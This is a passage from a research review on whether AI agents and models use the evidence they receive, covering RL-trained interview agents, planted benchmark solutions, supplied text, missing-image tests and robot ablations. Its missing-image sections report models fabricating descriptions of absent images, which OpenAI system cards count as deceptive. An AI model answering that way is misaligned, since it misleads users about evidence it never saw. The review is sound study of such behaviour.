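The theorem relies heavily on its assumption about the gain from one question. $C$ depends on the questions the agent actually asks, so an agent that updates perfectly but rarely asks anything useful also has a low $C$. In the two-door example with $q = 0.1$ and $u = 1$, the average gain in confidence is 0.05, but a single useful question raises confidence by 0.5. The theorem covers this agent only if the fixed multiple is at least ten, which weakens the limit. The proof also requires that the agent's upward moves never add up to more than a perfect reasoner could still learn. This condition is missing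 from the numbered assumptions, and an agent whose confidence wavers at random would violate it.

### Replacing every reply with "Unknown"

Zou and colleagues then replaced all the patient's replies in MediQ with "Unknown" and compared the effect before and after reinforcement learning. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their figures.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
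| Accuracy with real replies | 41.25% | 61.00% |
| Accuracy with "Unknown" | 30.50% | 55.50% |
| Drop in points | 10.75 | 5.50 |
| Drop as a share of accuracy with real replies | 26% | 9% |
| Drop as a share of errors made with "Unknown" | 15% | 12% |

Over the same training, a measure of how consistently the agent kept to its first judgement rose from 78.7 to 92.8. Zou and colleagues conclude that the trained agent uses the conversation less and has become more stubborn.

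A smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean that the agent uses evidence less. Training raised accuracy without real replies by 25 points, so the agent had learned to get far more from the opening description, leaving fewer mistakes for the replies to correct. Real replies removed about 15% of the remaining errors before training and 12% afterwards (last row), a much smaller change than the fall from 10.75 points to 5.50 suggests. An agent should also change its mind less often if its first judgement is right more often.

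Accuracy also measures only the net effect of the replies. If they turned 20% of answers from wrong to right and 14.5% from right to wrong, the drop would be 5.5 points even though the replies had changed more than a third of the answers. "Unknown" is also an observation, and a long run of such unhelpful replies may have confused the untrained agent, while the trained one may have learned to cope with them.

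The other results support part of the conclusion. The questions brought out no more facts after training, and the agent updated poorly in the comparison with fixed questions, so most of the gain in reward probably came from something other than better questioning. But the "Unknown" test can't show whether the agent would ignore a reply that contradicted its first judgement, because "Unknown" doesn't contradict anything. It is also unclear which training run the test used, because the main results for MediQ after ordinary training are 50.50% for one model and 63.50% for the other, and neither matches 61.00%.

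Self-locking differs from template collapse, because a locked agent's answer can still depend closely on the opening description.

### Giving credit to single turns

The proposed remedy, AReW (short for advantage reweighting), gives the agent feedback on individual turns:

1. Label each question $+1$ if it brought out new information and $-1$ if it didn't. Label each update by whether the agent's confidence in the correct answer rose or fell.
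2. Divide a fixed amount of extra credit, $\lambda$, equally among the turns labelled $+1$, and take the same amount away from the turns labelled $-1$.
3. Add the result to the advantages that ordinary training calculates from the final reward.

With four useful questions and six useless ones, each useful question gains $\lambda/4$ and each useless one loses $\lambda/6$. The adjustments sum to zero, so the agent can't earn more credit just by asking more questions. Labelling the updates requires the correct answer, which is available during training.

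The table compares ordinary training with AReW using both kinds of label. In the preference task, the agent has to work out what a simulated user likes. FloDial is a troubleshooting task.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-7B, AReW | Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | Llama-3.1-8B, AReW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, three attributes at a time | 18.33 | 80.33 | 11.00 | 77.67 |
| MediQ | 50.50 | 61.25 | 63.50 | 70.75 |
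| FloDial, hard version | 21.33 | 42.33 | 31.00 | 49.00 |

Across seven tasks, two models and two versions of the method, AReW scored higher in all 28 comparisons. Zou and colleagues count 27 of the gains as notable, and the smallest was 0.4 points. The agents also asked more informative questions and updated better, which is partly to be expected because they were trained on labels for both.

In theory, AReW helps as long as its labels are right more than half the time, with more weight on the turns that matter most. Zou and colleagues tested this by flipping labels at random. On the preference task, Qwen's score fell from 80.3 to 40.0 with 10% of labels flipped, but was 65.0 with 20% flipped and 30.3 with 50%. At 50%, the labels contain no information, so AReW should not help, but the score was still 12 points above ordinary training. Scores may vary a lot between runs, or the adjustments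 may help for some other reason, but neither is likely to explain the 60-point gain with no labels flipped.

AReW also helped on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, where an agent can fix a phone problem with its own tools or guide the user through the repair. Under ordinary training, the agent left more and more of the work to the simulated user. With AReW, it kept using its own tools and averaged a reward of 0.50 instead of 0.20.

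### Solutions that agents leave alone

Agents often don't follow up evidence, even when they get it without asking. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (bugs in real software), the solution was a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents do everyday jobs such as managing email through simulated apps, it was an extra command, described in the help text as returning the complete solution to the task.

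The table gives the range across three models, as a share of all runs.

| Benchmark | Solution appeared in the agent's output | Agent opened or called it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |

These benchmarks test different steps. A folder listing that includes solution.sh shows only that the file exists, so an agent that never opens it has failed to seek the evidence inside. AppWorld's help text explains what the command does, so an agent that reads it and never calls the command has received the important fact but not used it.

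When Engländer and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from low to high, its use of the planted solution rose from 11% to 37% on Terminal-Bench and from 0.8% to 17.4% on SWE-Bench. On AppWorld it never exceeded 0.5%. A prompt telling the agent to investigate every file it found raised use of the solution on Terminal-Bench from 23% to 37%. The same prompt raised success on the original tasks, which had no planted solution, from 40.0% to 44.5%.

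In all four comparisons on SWE-Bench, agents used the solution less when they had a file editor as well as a command line. Engländer and colleagues write that restricting agents to the command line roughly doubles use, but this holds for only one of the two agent programs they tested. With the other program, the restriction raised use from 11.3% to 17.4% for one model and from 19.0% to 21.5% for the second. Agents were also better at fixing bugs with the editor, so using the solution more didn't always go with better work. In one case, success on the original tasks was 50.8% with the editor and 5.8% without it.

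Narrow training also seems to reduce how often agents use the evidence they receive. The researchers fine-tuned copies of one model on either AppWorld tasks or a broader set of command-line tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained copies succeeded more often on a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but used the planted solution less (3.7% against 6.3%). Given ten attempts, the broadly trained copies solved slightly more tasks, which suggests they tried a wider range of approaches. The comparison shows an effect of training breadth, but determining whether fine-tuning in general makes agents less curious would require testing the model before fine-tuning.

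### Is it wrong to leave a planted answer alone?

An agent that avoids a file called solution.sh may be behaving properly, like a student who finds the answer key before an exam and doesn't copy from it. Whether this counts as a failure by the definition used here depends on what the user wants. The solution is valuable if the user just needs the job done, but not if they want to find out what the agent can do.

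Engländer and colleagues checked whether the agents were deliberately choosing not to use what they had discovered. They had another model read what the agents wrote in the three turns after each discovery. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and in at most 4.9% of cases an agent said it would rather solve the task itself. In the AppWorld runs where an agent saw the command but didn't call it, gpt-oss-120b failed to mention the command 78% of the time, and GLM-4.7 99.6% of the time.

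On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution 37% of the time, and 53% of the time when researchers interrupted it to ask whether anything it had observed might be relevant. The question did not give the agent permission to use an answer key, so the increase suggests that it had sometimes overlooked the file. When the file was renamed README.md, the rate was almost unchanged at 37.5%. Opening a README would not seem like cheating, so reluctance to cheat is unlikely to explain most of the unopened files on Terminal-Bench.

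The evidence from AppWorld is weaker. The command there was openly described as giving away the answer, so this is the case where agents would have the most reason to hold back, and more reasoning hardly increased its use. A model trained not to exploit tests might avoid such a command without writing down why, and the judge would record this as no mention. The study therefore rules out frequent, explicit refusal but not a trained habit of avoiding answer keys. A better test would plant something useful and clearly legitimate, such as a note that one of the apps had changed its date format.

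Engländer and colleagues conclude that current agents work as "open-loop sequence generators", but the agents are not open-loop by the strict definition, since they respond to many other things that their commands return. The models in the study are no longer among the strongest, so newer ones may have different rates.

### Seeing the correct value and answering with another

An agent can also have the right number in front of it and still give a wrong answer. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026), in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions about the output of PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water. The program always produces the same output from the same input. The researchers could therefore rerun all 11,007 simulations that the agents had set up and check where each numerical answer went wrong:

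- **Build:** did the agent's simulation produce the correct value?
- **Exposure:** if so, did that value reach the agent?
- **Closure:** if the agent saw the value, did it answer with it?

The build rate depends on how well the agent sought the evidence, the exposure rate measures how often it received the evidence, and the closure rate combines updating and acting on it. Multiplying the three rates gives the share of answers that were correct and based on the correct value. The other correct answers came from guesses and near misses.

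In one condition, the agent received the simulator's report directly in its context. In another, it received a table of contents and had to open the report. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not open the report in 42–60% of runs. Instead, they usually read a file they had told the simulator to write, which gave the same results to more digits.

For one question, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's own file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read its own file, cut off the last two digits instead of rounding, and chose 2.750. When rounding led to the right option and cutting off digits led to a wrong one, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong option in 26 of 35 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1 of 35.

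The table shows GPT-5.2's results. Accuracy covers all 158 questions, while build, exposure and closure cover the 137 with numerical answers.

| How the agent got the report | Left it unopened | Build | Exposure | Closure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In its context | 0% | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% | 67.7% |
| As a file | 60.3% | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% | 58.0% |
| As a file, with a rule for rounding | 55.1% | 66.4% | 89.0% | 81.5% | 59.5% |
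| As a file, with an instruction to answer from it | 0% | 63.1% | 95.4% | 98.8% | 66.8% |

GPT-5.2 produced the correct value about as often when the report was in its context as when it had to open a file to read it, but it was less likely to answer with that value when the report was in a file. To confirm this, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 just after a successful simulation and continued from the same point under both conditions. Accuracy was 71.2% with the report in context and 61.8% with the report in a file.

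Telling the agent to round correctly didn't help, but telling it to answer from the report did. This suggests that the choice of file caused the problem. However, the successful instruction also warned that the unrounded values in other files could match a neighbouring option.

This failure is narrower than ignoring evidence altogether. The agents did use the simulation, but they read it from a copy that was harder to match to the options. The options often differed only in the last digit, and a difference such as pH 2.750 versus 2.751 would rarely matter to a chemist. GPT-5.4 also skipped the report in about four out of ten runs, with no detectable loss of accuracy overall.

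### Supplied text and memory

What a language model learned before it was given a task can also compete with what it observes. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) studied how this competition is affected by instruction tuning, which trains a model on example requests and good responses. One would expect such training to make the model rely more on text a user supplies. To measure that reliance, the researchers supplied text that contradicted well-known facts and counted how often the model's answer followed the supplied text.

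In Llama 2 7B, this rate rose from 30% to about 60% early in training and then fell to around 35%, while scores on standard tests kept improving. Goyal and colleagues named this pattern context-parametric inversion and found it in three model families and with three training datasets. Removing facts that appeared in both the training data and the test didn't prevent the fall. According to the project page for *Context-Parametric Inversion*, it also occurred when every training example included supplied text.

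They trace the fall to examples in which the supplied text repeats what the model already knows. If a passage mentions that Emmy loved playing the violin, a model has to read it to answer which instrument Emmy played. But if the passage says the same of Einstein, the model can answer from memory without reading it.

The timing follows from the training gradient. As in gradient starvation, each example's influence is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the correct answer. Suppose $p$ starts at 0.1 for Emmy and 0.6 for Einstein. Their influences are 0.9 and 0.4, so training mostly teaches the model to read the passage. Later, $p$ might be 0.99 for Emmy and 0.9 for Einstein. The influences are then 0.01 and 0.1, so the Einstein example, which also rewards recall, has ten times the influence of the Emmy example. Goyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a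 one-layer network, but the remedies they derived from it had limited success.

More recent studies have found that the effect depends on how the supplied text is written. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. It presented the same false fact either as one short sentence or as a detailed passage, and measured how often the model accepted it.

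| Model | Short sentence, base | Short sentence, tuned | Detailed passage, base | Detailed passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Pandere and colleagues regard the tuned models' resistance to short sentences as good judgement, because the sentences were false and unsupported. This is a fair reason not to treat every fall in reliance as a failure. But the detailed passages were just as false, and the tuned models nearly always accepted them. The study also compares only the start and end of tuning, so it can't show whether reliance rose before it fell.

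Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026) tracked Llama-3.2-1B through training in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*. The model kept following the supplied text about 80–90% of the time on two sets of false passages, including one from Goyal and colleagues, so a large fall in this rate doesn't always occur. But after training on example responses, the model increasingly favoured short, fluent passages that shared words with the question. Wangsajaya and colleagues call this a shortcut, because the model relies on how easy a passage is to read instead of judging whether it is relevant. Later training on people's preferences could reverse or strengthen this tendency, depending on the data.

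Results also differ between models. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that tuned models were generally no more likely than base models to accept statements that contradicted their memory, but the tuned version of Qwen3-8B accepted them 18.1% more often than its base version. In *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) link this loss to the chat template, the formatting that separates a user's message from the model's reply.

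Training on more supplied text has mixed results as a remedy. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), Qwen3 models fine-tuned this way became more accurate when the text supported the right answer, but generally less accurate when it was missing or wrong. *Task Matters* (2025) likewise concludes that relying more on supplied text can help with some tasks and do harm where the model's own knowledge should prevail.

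## Testing dependence by removing or changing an input

Many of the experiments described so far are forms of channel ablation. In outline, the procedure is:

1. Choose a channel, such as the camera or the instruction.
2. Choose what replaces it: nothing, a blank, the same input from another case, or a version with one detail changed.
3. Hold everything else fixed.
4. Compare the actions with and without the change.
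5. Compare the scores.

The third step is difficult when a policy acts many times. Once the change alters one action, the policy's later observations differ too. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing actions on recorded observations, so that both versions have the same history. They can then measure scores in separate full runs. They also need to know how much behaviour varies when nothing changes. If a chatbot gives a different answer 12% of the time when someone repeats the same question, a rate of 15% after ablation is very weak evidence that its answers depend on the removed input.

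### What the replacement can show

In the two-door room, the left door is correct 90% of the time and the sign is always right. The table compares a policy that follows the sign with one that always goes left.

| What replaces the sign | Reward, follows the sign | Reward, always goes left | How often the first policy's action changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original sign | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0% |
| A blank sign | 0.9 if a blank sends it left, 0.1 if right | 0.9 | 10% or 90% |
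| The sign from another random case | 0.82 | 0.9 | 18% |
| A sign pointing the other way | 0.0 | 0.9 | 100% |

Replacing an input with a blank, or removing it, shows what a policy does without that evidence. This matters because cameras fail and uploads go missing. But the result depends on how the policy happens to treat blanks, and training may never have determined that behavior.

An input swapped in from another case looks normal by itself, but a random swap often leaves the relevant fact unchanged. Here the new sign points the same way as the old one 82% of the time, so even a policy that depends completely on the sign changes its action in only 18% of cases. The researcher should count only the swaps that change what the policy ought to do.

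Changing one relevant detail so that a different action becomes correct gives the clearest result. The input still looks familiar, and the researcher can check whether the action changed in the right direction. The disadvantage is that someone usually has to write each change and confirm the new correct answer.

### What the data allow and what the model does

Another way to investigate a channel is to train a new model without it, which researchers call a partial-input baseline. It measures how well a policy can do without the channel, rather than whether an existing policy uses it. In the room above, a policy trained without the sign would earn 0.9, whether or not a policy trained with the sign follows it.

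In natural language inference, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies the hypothesis as true, false or undetermined given the premise. Models trained only on the hypotheses do surprisingly well, partly because the people who wrote the false hypotheses often used certain words, such as "sleeping". Many researchers took this result as a reason to doubt that models trained on both sentences use the premise.

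Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested the ordinary models directly. On the SNLI dataset, a model trained without the premise was right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for one trained with it. They then selected examples that a simple model or the model without the premise had answered correctly, and rewrote the premise to make a different answer correct. In one example, the hypothesis that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert is false because the original premise has her walking the ox in a green field. The edited premise has the ox carrying her through the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true.

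A model that relied on the hypothesis alone would repeat its old answer after the context was edited. The ordinary model gave the new correct answer to about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples and about 75% of another 300 from a related task, so it must have used the context. But it did so unevenly, with an accuracy of only 42% when the edit changed the correct answer from "undetermined" to "true". The paper's statement that accuracy was consistently above 70% therefore isn't quite right.

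The second half of the paper's title also holds for fewer models than it suggests. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the test in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* so they could apply it to ten datasets. They took examples that a model had answered "true" or "false", replaced each premise with one from another random example, and counted how often the model changed its answer. The two sentences were now unrelated, so the right answer was nearly always "undetermined".

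Models trained on RTE, a small inference dataset, changed their answers at least 97% of the time, while models trained on MNLI, a larger one, did so only 47–82% of the time. A partial-input baseline could not have predicted this, because it does well on MNLI but even better on several reading-comprehension datasets, where the full models changed their answers more than 95% of the time. The baseline was more informative when it did badly, because full models trained on datasets where it did badly mostly responded to both inputs.

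Accuracy was an equally poor indicator of dependence on the input. As Elazar and colleagues added worked examples to GPT-3's prompt, its accuracy on MNLI improved, but the share of answers it changed fell from 92.9% to 62.0%.

A model could pass a random-swap test by noticing that the two sentences share no words, without understanding either. This may explain why training on mismatched pairs raised one model's score from 71.5% to 99.7% while its ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The swapped sentences also have to be unrelated, so that "undetermined" is the right answer. The team hand-checked 50 pairs per dataset and dropped SNLI, where that answer was right only 70% of the time. SNLI's sentences describe photographs, and two random captions about a man can easily contradict each other.

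### Models that describe missing images

In *Mirage*, the largest recent study of this kind, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as chest X-rays, birds and number plates, and sent them to AI models with no image attached. They called a response a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. On average, they produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Adding a standard instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them.

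Gemini 3 Pro invented specific details, including a Texas number plate and a count of exactly 98 people in a crowd. The researchers also asked it for a diagnosis 200 times in each of five medical fields, falsely stating in the prompt that an image was attached. It reported diseases more often than normal findings, and many of the diagnoses would have called for urgent treatment.

They then removed the images from six widely used benchmarks. Four models kept, on average, 70–80% of their usual accuracy. This figure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 80% with images would keep 62.5% of its accuracy by guessing at random. The paper reports enough counts to correct for this on three benchmarks. The last column of the table shows the share of above-chance accuracy that each model kept, assuming four options per question on MMMU-Pro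 and five on the other two.

| Model and benchmark | Without images | With images | Share kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MMMU-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
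| Gemini 3 Pro, MicroVQA | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

Asadi and colleagues write that, in every case, accuracy without images was higher than the extra accuracy the images added, but in the last two rows it was lower. The prompts for the medical benchmarks also named the dataset. According to the paper's own measurements, this raises accuracy without images, probably because the models had encountered similar questions in training.

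Even after these corrections, models can earn a large part of each score without the image. But they do use images when they have them, since every row shows a gain of at least 17 points. A model that describes an absent image has failed to notice that evidence is missing, but it can still respond well to real images.

As a partial-input baseline, the researchers trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading image model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that many of the answers can be predicted from patterns in the questions. It doesn't show whether the image models or the radiologists used those patterns.

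### Why asking for a guess lowered the scores

To find questions that can be answered without the image, benchmark designers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, it scored lower on all three benchmarks they tested than when they left the image out without telling it. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and the same in two.

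They suggest that a model answers cautiously when it is asked to guess, relying on what the question explicitly states. If nothing alerts it to the missing image, it proceeds as if it had one and makes up a description that fits the question. The description can draw on associations from training, including patterns in the wording of benchmark questions. They present this as an inference because they didn't examine the model's internal workings.

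The result may have a simpler explanation. The added text said that the image was missing and asked for a guess and a written reason, and any of these could have affected accuracy. It also made the prompt less like the benchmark questions the model may have seen in training. Whatever the cause, a designer who tests a model by asking it to guess will underestimate how many questions it can answer without the image.

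The paper's proposed remedy, B-Clean, deletes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without its image. With three models, it removed about three quarters of each benchmark. Luck must account for a good part of this, since if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of questions. The remaining questions are also biased against the models, because they are the ones that every model got wrong without the image. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the cleaned MicroVQA was 15.4%, less than the 20% expected from random guessing. The researchers therefore recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

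### Missing-image tests by AI companies

OpenAI used a test like this before releasing GPT-5. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes removing all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. OpenAI classified 9% of the responses from GPT-5's reasoning version as deceptive, compared with 87% for the earlier model o3. The company had trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing inputs, including missing images, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Because the test was close to this training, the improvement might be smaller for other kinds of missing evidence.

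Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeated the test for GPT-5.2 and counted how often the model attempted an answer. The first results looked alarming, but OpenAI traced part of the problem to prompts with strict output rules. For example, a model told to reply with only an integer can't say that the image is missing without breaking the rule.

| Output rules | GPT-5.1 answered anyway | GPT-5.2 answered anyway |
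|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54.0% |

The format explains only part of the increase. Even when lenient rules let it object, GPT-5.2 answered about 20 percentage points more often than GPT-5.1, whose answer rate barely changed with the rules. These figures aren't comparable with GPT-5's 9%, because the earlier card counted only deceptive responses, not every attempt to answer.

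OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports deception rates for a later model, which rewrote the last reply in conversations representative of real use. This gives a better idea of how common deceptive replies are, but it can't isolate the effect of one missing input. Anthropic seems to run a related test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the company's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 93.8% when context was missing, up from 80.8% for the best earlier model.

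### Robots given the wrong picture

A robot can't report that its camera image is missing, but its movements are easy to measure. In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model on short movements with instructions such as "move upward to approach the target". They then changed the image while keeping the instruction and the robot's joint readings fixed, and checked the direction of the predicted movement. Each row of the table covers 100 cases. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the predicted and demonstrated movements, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite.

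| Image | Moved in the instructed direction | Similarity to the demonstrated movement |
|---|---|---|
| The one paired with the instruction | 98% | 0.95 |
| None | 63% | 0.16 |
| Another from the same scene | 66% | 0.37 |
| One from a movement in the opposite direction | 35% | 0.03 |

When the image and the instruction conflicted, the robot moved the way the image suggested more often than the 50% expected by chance. With the original image, it had seemed to follow instructions almost perfectly. A test of task success alone would have missed this reliance on the image, because the image and the instruction always agreed in training.

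Lin and colleagues conclude that standard training doesn't reliably tie actions to language. The second row is weak evidence, since the model had never trained without an image and may have malfunctioned. The last row is better evidence, though it also shows that the instruction had some effect. Given an image from a downward movement and the matching instruction, the model would presumably produce upward motion about 2% of the time. Given the same kind of image with the instruction and joint readings from an upward movement, it produced upward motion 35% of the time. Some of that increase may come from the joint readings, which no longer matched the arm's position in the image.

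Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning is a different test, because a good policy should behave the same. In *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) translated the instructions in LIBERO, the robot benchmark described earlier, into nine languages. Average success fell by roughly 30 to 50 percentage points. For the model OpenVLA-OFT, the drop depended heavily on the task. In LIBERO Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal the task, success fell from 97.9% to between 6% and 15%, about what the LangForce experiments found for a model trained without instructions. In LIBERO Object, it fell from 98.4% to 97.8% in Spanish, but to 73.2% in Arabic. If the policy had ignored its instructions in LIBERO Object, the language would have made no difference. An unfamiliar script can apparently disrupt a policy even when the scene reveals the task.

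Dong and colleagues also estimated when during a task language matters. At each step $t$ they calculated

$$r_t = \frac{g_t^{\text{lang}}}{g_t^{\text{vis}} + \epsilon},$$

where $g_t^{\text{lang}}$ is how strongly a tiny change to one piece of the instruction would affect the action, averaged over all the pieces, and $g_t^{\text{vis}}$ is the same for the image. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The steps with a high ratio tended to be those where a translated instruction changed the model's internal state most, and they made up only part of each task. Averaging over a whole task can therefore hide strong dependence at a few decisive moments.

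The ratio is useful for comparing steps, but a value above 1 doesn't mean language matters more than vision. Suppose each of 20 pieces of text has an effect of 0.02 and each of 500 pieces of image has an effect of 0.01. The ratio is about 2, yet the effects add up to 0.4 for the text and 5 for the image. A gradient also measures only the effect of tiny changes, so it can mislead about the effect of replacing a whole instruction.

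### Copying internal states between runs

Ablation shows that an instruction affects behaviour. Activation patching helps to find where in the network this happens. Activations are the numbers that a network's layers calculate and pass on, and the method copies some of them from one run into another:

1. Run the policy with the original instruction and save the activations.
2. Run it again with a changed instruction and everything else the same.
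3. Repeat the second run, but replace the activations at one layer with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far this moves the output back towards that of the first run.

Suppose the error in the robot's predicted movement is 0.10 with the original instruction and 0.50 with the changed one. If copying one layer's activations lowers the error to 0.20, it has removed 0.30 of the 0.40 that the change added. Most of the relevant difference between the two instructions must have passed through that layer.

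In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026), Wulff and Cangelosi applied this method to two robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten long LIBERO tasks and changed the instructions in five ways: substituting a synonym, substituting a more general word such as "fruit" for "apple", reversing a direction, naming an object that wasn't in the scene, and removing the instruction entirely.

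Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and to empty instructions. In GR00T, the effects were concentrated in the early layers, near those that bring in information from the instruction. In π0.5, they appeared in the earliest layers and some later ones. Naming an absent object had little effect. In GR00T, it had about the same effect as using a synonym, although a synonym should make no difference and an absent object makes the task impossible. The model may have responded more to unfamiliar wording than to meaning, or the scene may have allowed only one sensible action.

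A separate run for every layer takes a lot of compute, so the researchers first used an approximation called attribution patching. It multiplies the difference between the saved and current activations by the gradient, which predicts the effect assuming the network responds linearly. The estimates had a correlation with true patching results of 0.95 for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5. The approximation can fail when a unit has a threshold. For example, if a unit outputs zero until its input exceeds 1 and then outputs the excess, raising the input from 0 to 3 raises the output by 2. But the gradient at 0 is zero, so the approximation predicts no effect.

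Patching can't show whether a model uses its instruction correctly. Wulff and Cangelosi always measured error against the original demonstration. If the instruction changes from "left" to "right", a robot that obeys it will move away from the demonstration, and its error will rise just as it would if the robot were confused. They suggest letting the robot carry out the altered task to distinguish obedience from confusion.

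Interfering with some late layers had the opposite of the expected effect. The researchers think that other parts of the network may compensate when one part receives bad information, as happens in some language models. If so, the test can make a layer look less important than it is.

### When two inputs carry the same information

One external channel can substitute for another in the same way. Suppose the two doors are equally likely to be correct and the room has two identical signs, A and B, that always indicate the correct door. A policy that finds no sign picks a door at random. The table gives the average reward of three policies.

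| Policy | Both signs | A removed | B removed | Both removed | A reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads A, or B if A is missing | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Reads only A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Reads only B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Removing either sign alone doesn't change the first policy's choices, so a researcher who tested one sign at a time would conclude that the policy used neither. Removing both reduces its accuracy to chance. Reversing A makes it choose the wrong door every time, because it follows A whenever A is present, even though it can choose correctly using only the other sign.

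Adding up the losses from removing each input separately can also overstate their combined contribution. Suppose sign A shows a colour and sign B explains which colour marks the correct door. Neither helps alone, so removing either one lowers performance by 0.5. The two losses add up to 1.0, twice what the signs contribute together.

One solution is to compute each sign's Shapley value, which is its contribution averaged over every order in which the signs could be removed. With two identical signs, removing the first has no effect and removing the second lowers performance by 0.5, so each gets 0.25. The number of combinations doubles with each added channel and reaches 1,024 for ten, so in practice researchers have to choose the channels most likely to overlap. Another solution is to leave earlier removals in place while testing later ones, as functional pruning did with the Atari policies.

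Overlap between inputs is easy to miss when one of them isn't a sensor. A policy with memory can work without its camera for one step because it has the previous frame in memory. In a medical benchmark, the patient's history may point to the same diagnosis as the scan. A model that answers correctly without the scan might still rely on the scan when it has both.

### When an unnatural input breaks the model

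An ablation can also make a policy look dependent on a channel it barely uses. Suppose a policy goes left when the following score is positive and right when it is negative:

$$s = 10g + 0.6\,(T - 20).$$

Here $g$ is $+1$ if a guard calls out "left" and $-1$ for "right", and $T$ is the room's temperature, which was always between 18 and 22 degrees in training. Within that range, temperature changes the score by at most 1.2, so the guard's call always decides the action. But if a researcher removes the thermometer reading by setting $T$ to zero, the temperature term becomes −12 and the policy goes right whatever the guard says. This result suggests that the policy depended on the temperature, but it comes from an input the policy had never encountered. Replacing the reading with one from another day, between 18 and 22 degrees, would not have changed the action.

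Elazar and colleagues gave this as their reason for swapping inputs instead of deleting them. A swap is still unnatural if the parts don't fit together, as when an instruction mentions an object that isn't in the picture, so it helps to take the replacement from a similar case. Another control is to disturb an irrelevant channel just as severely. If a strange wall colour lowers performance as much as a blank camera image does, the drop from the blank image isn't evidence that the policy needed the camera.

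Researchers can also blank a channel at random during training, so that the policy becomes familiar with blanks. The test result is then reliable for the new policy but not necessarily for the original one, which was trained without blanks. The TIDE experiments showed that familiarity with blanks doesn't extend to other replacements.

Blanks can also hide a policy's response to evidence, because a blank, like the "Unknown" replies in the medical interviews, contradicts nothing.

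### A short protocol

A researcher who wants to know whether a policy uses a channel could proceed as follows:

1. Write down beforehand which change to the input should alter the action, and in what way.
2. List everything else that could supply the same information, including memory and the wording of the question. Test these channels separately and together.
3. Repeat runs with unchanged inputs to measure how much behaviour varies by chance.
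4. Change one relevant detail so that a different action becomes correct. If that is too expensive, swap in inputs from similar cases and count only the swaps that should matter. Use blanks to find out whether the system notices missing evidence, and make sure it has a way to report it.
5. Change something irrelevant, such as the wording, by a similar amount. A good policy should keep doing the same thing.
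6. Compare actions on recorded inputs, then compare scores in full runs. Report the score expected from guessing next to both.
7. If possible, train a second model without the channel to find out how much the test requires it, and report the result separately.

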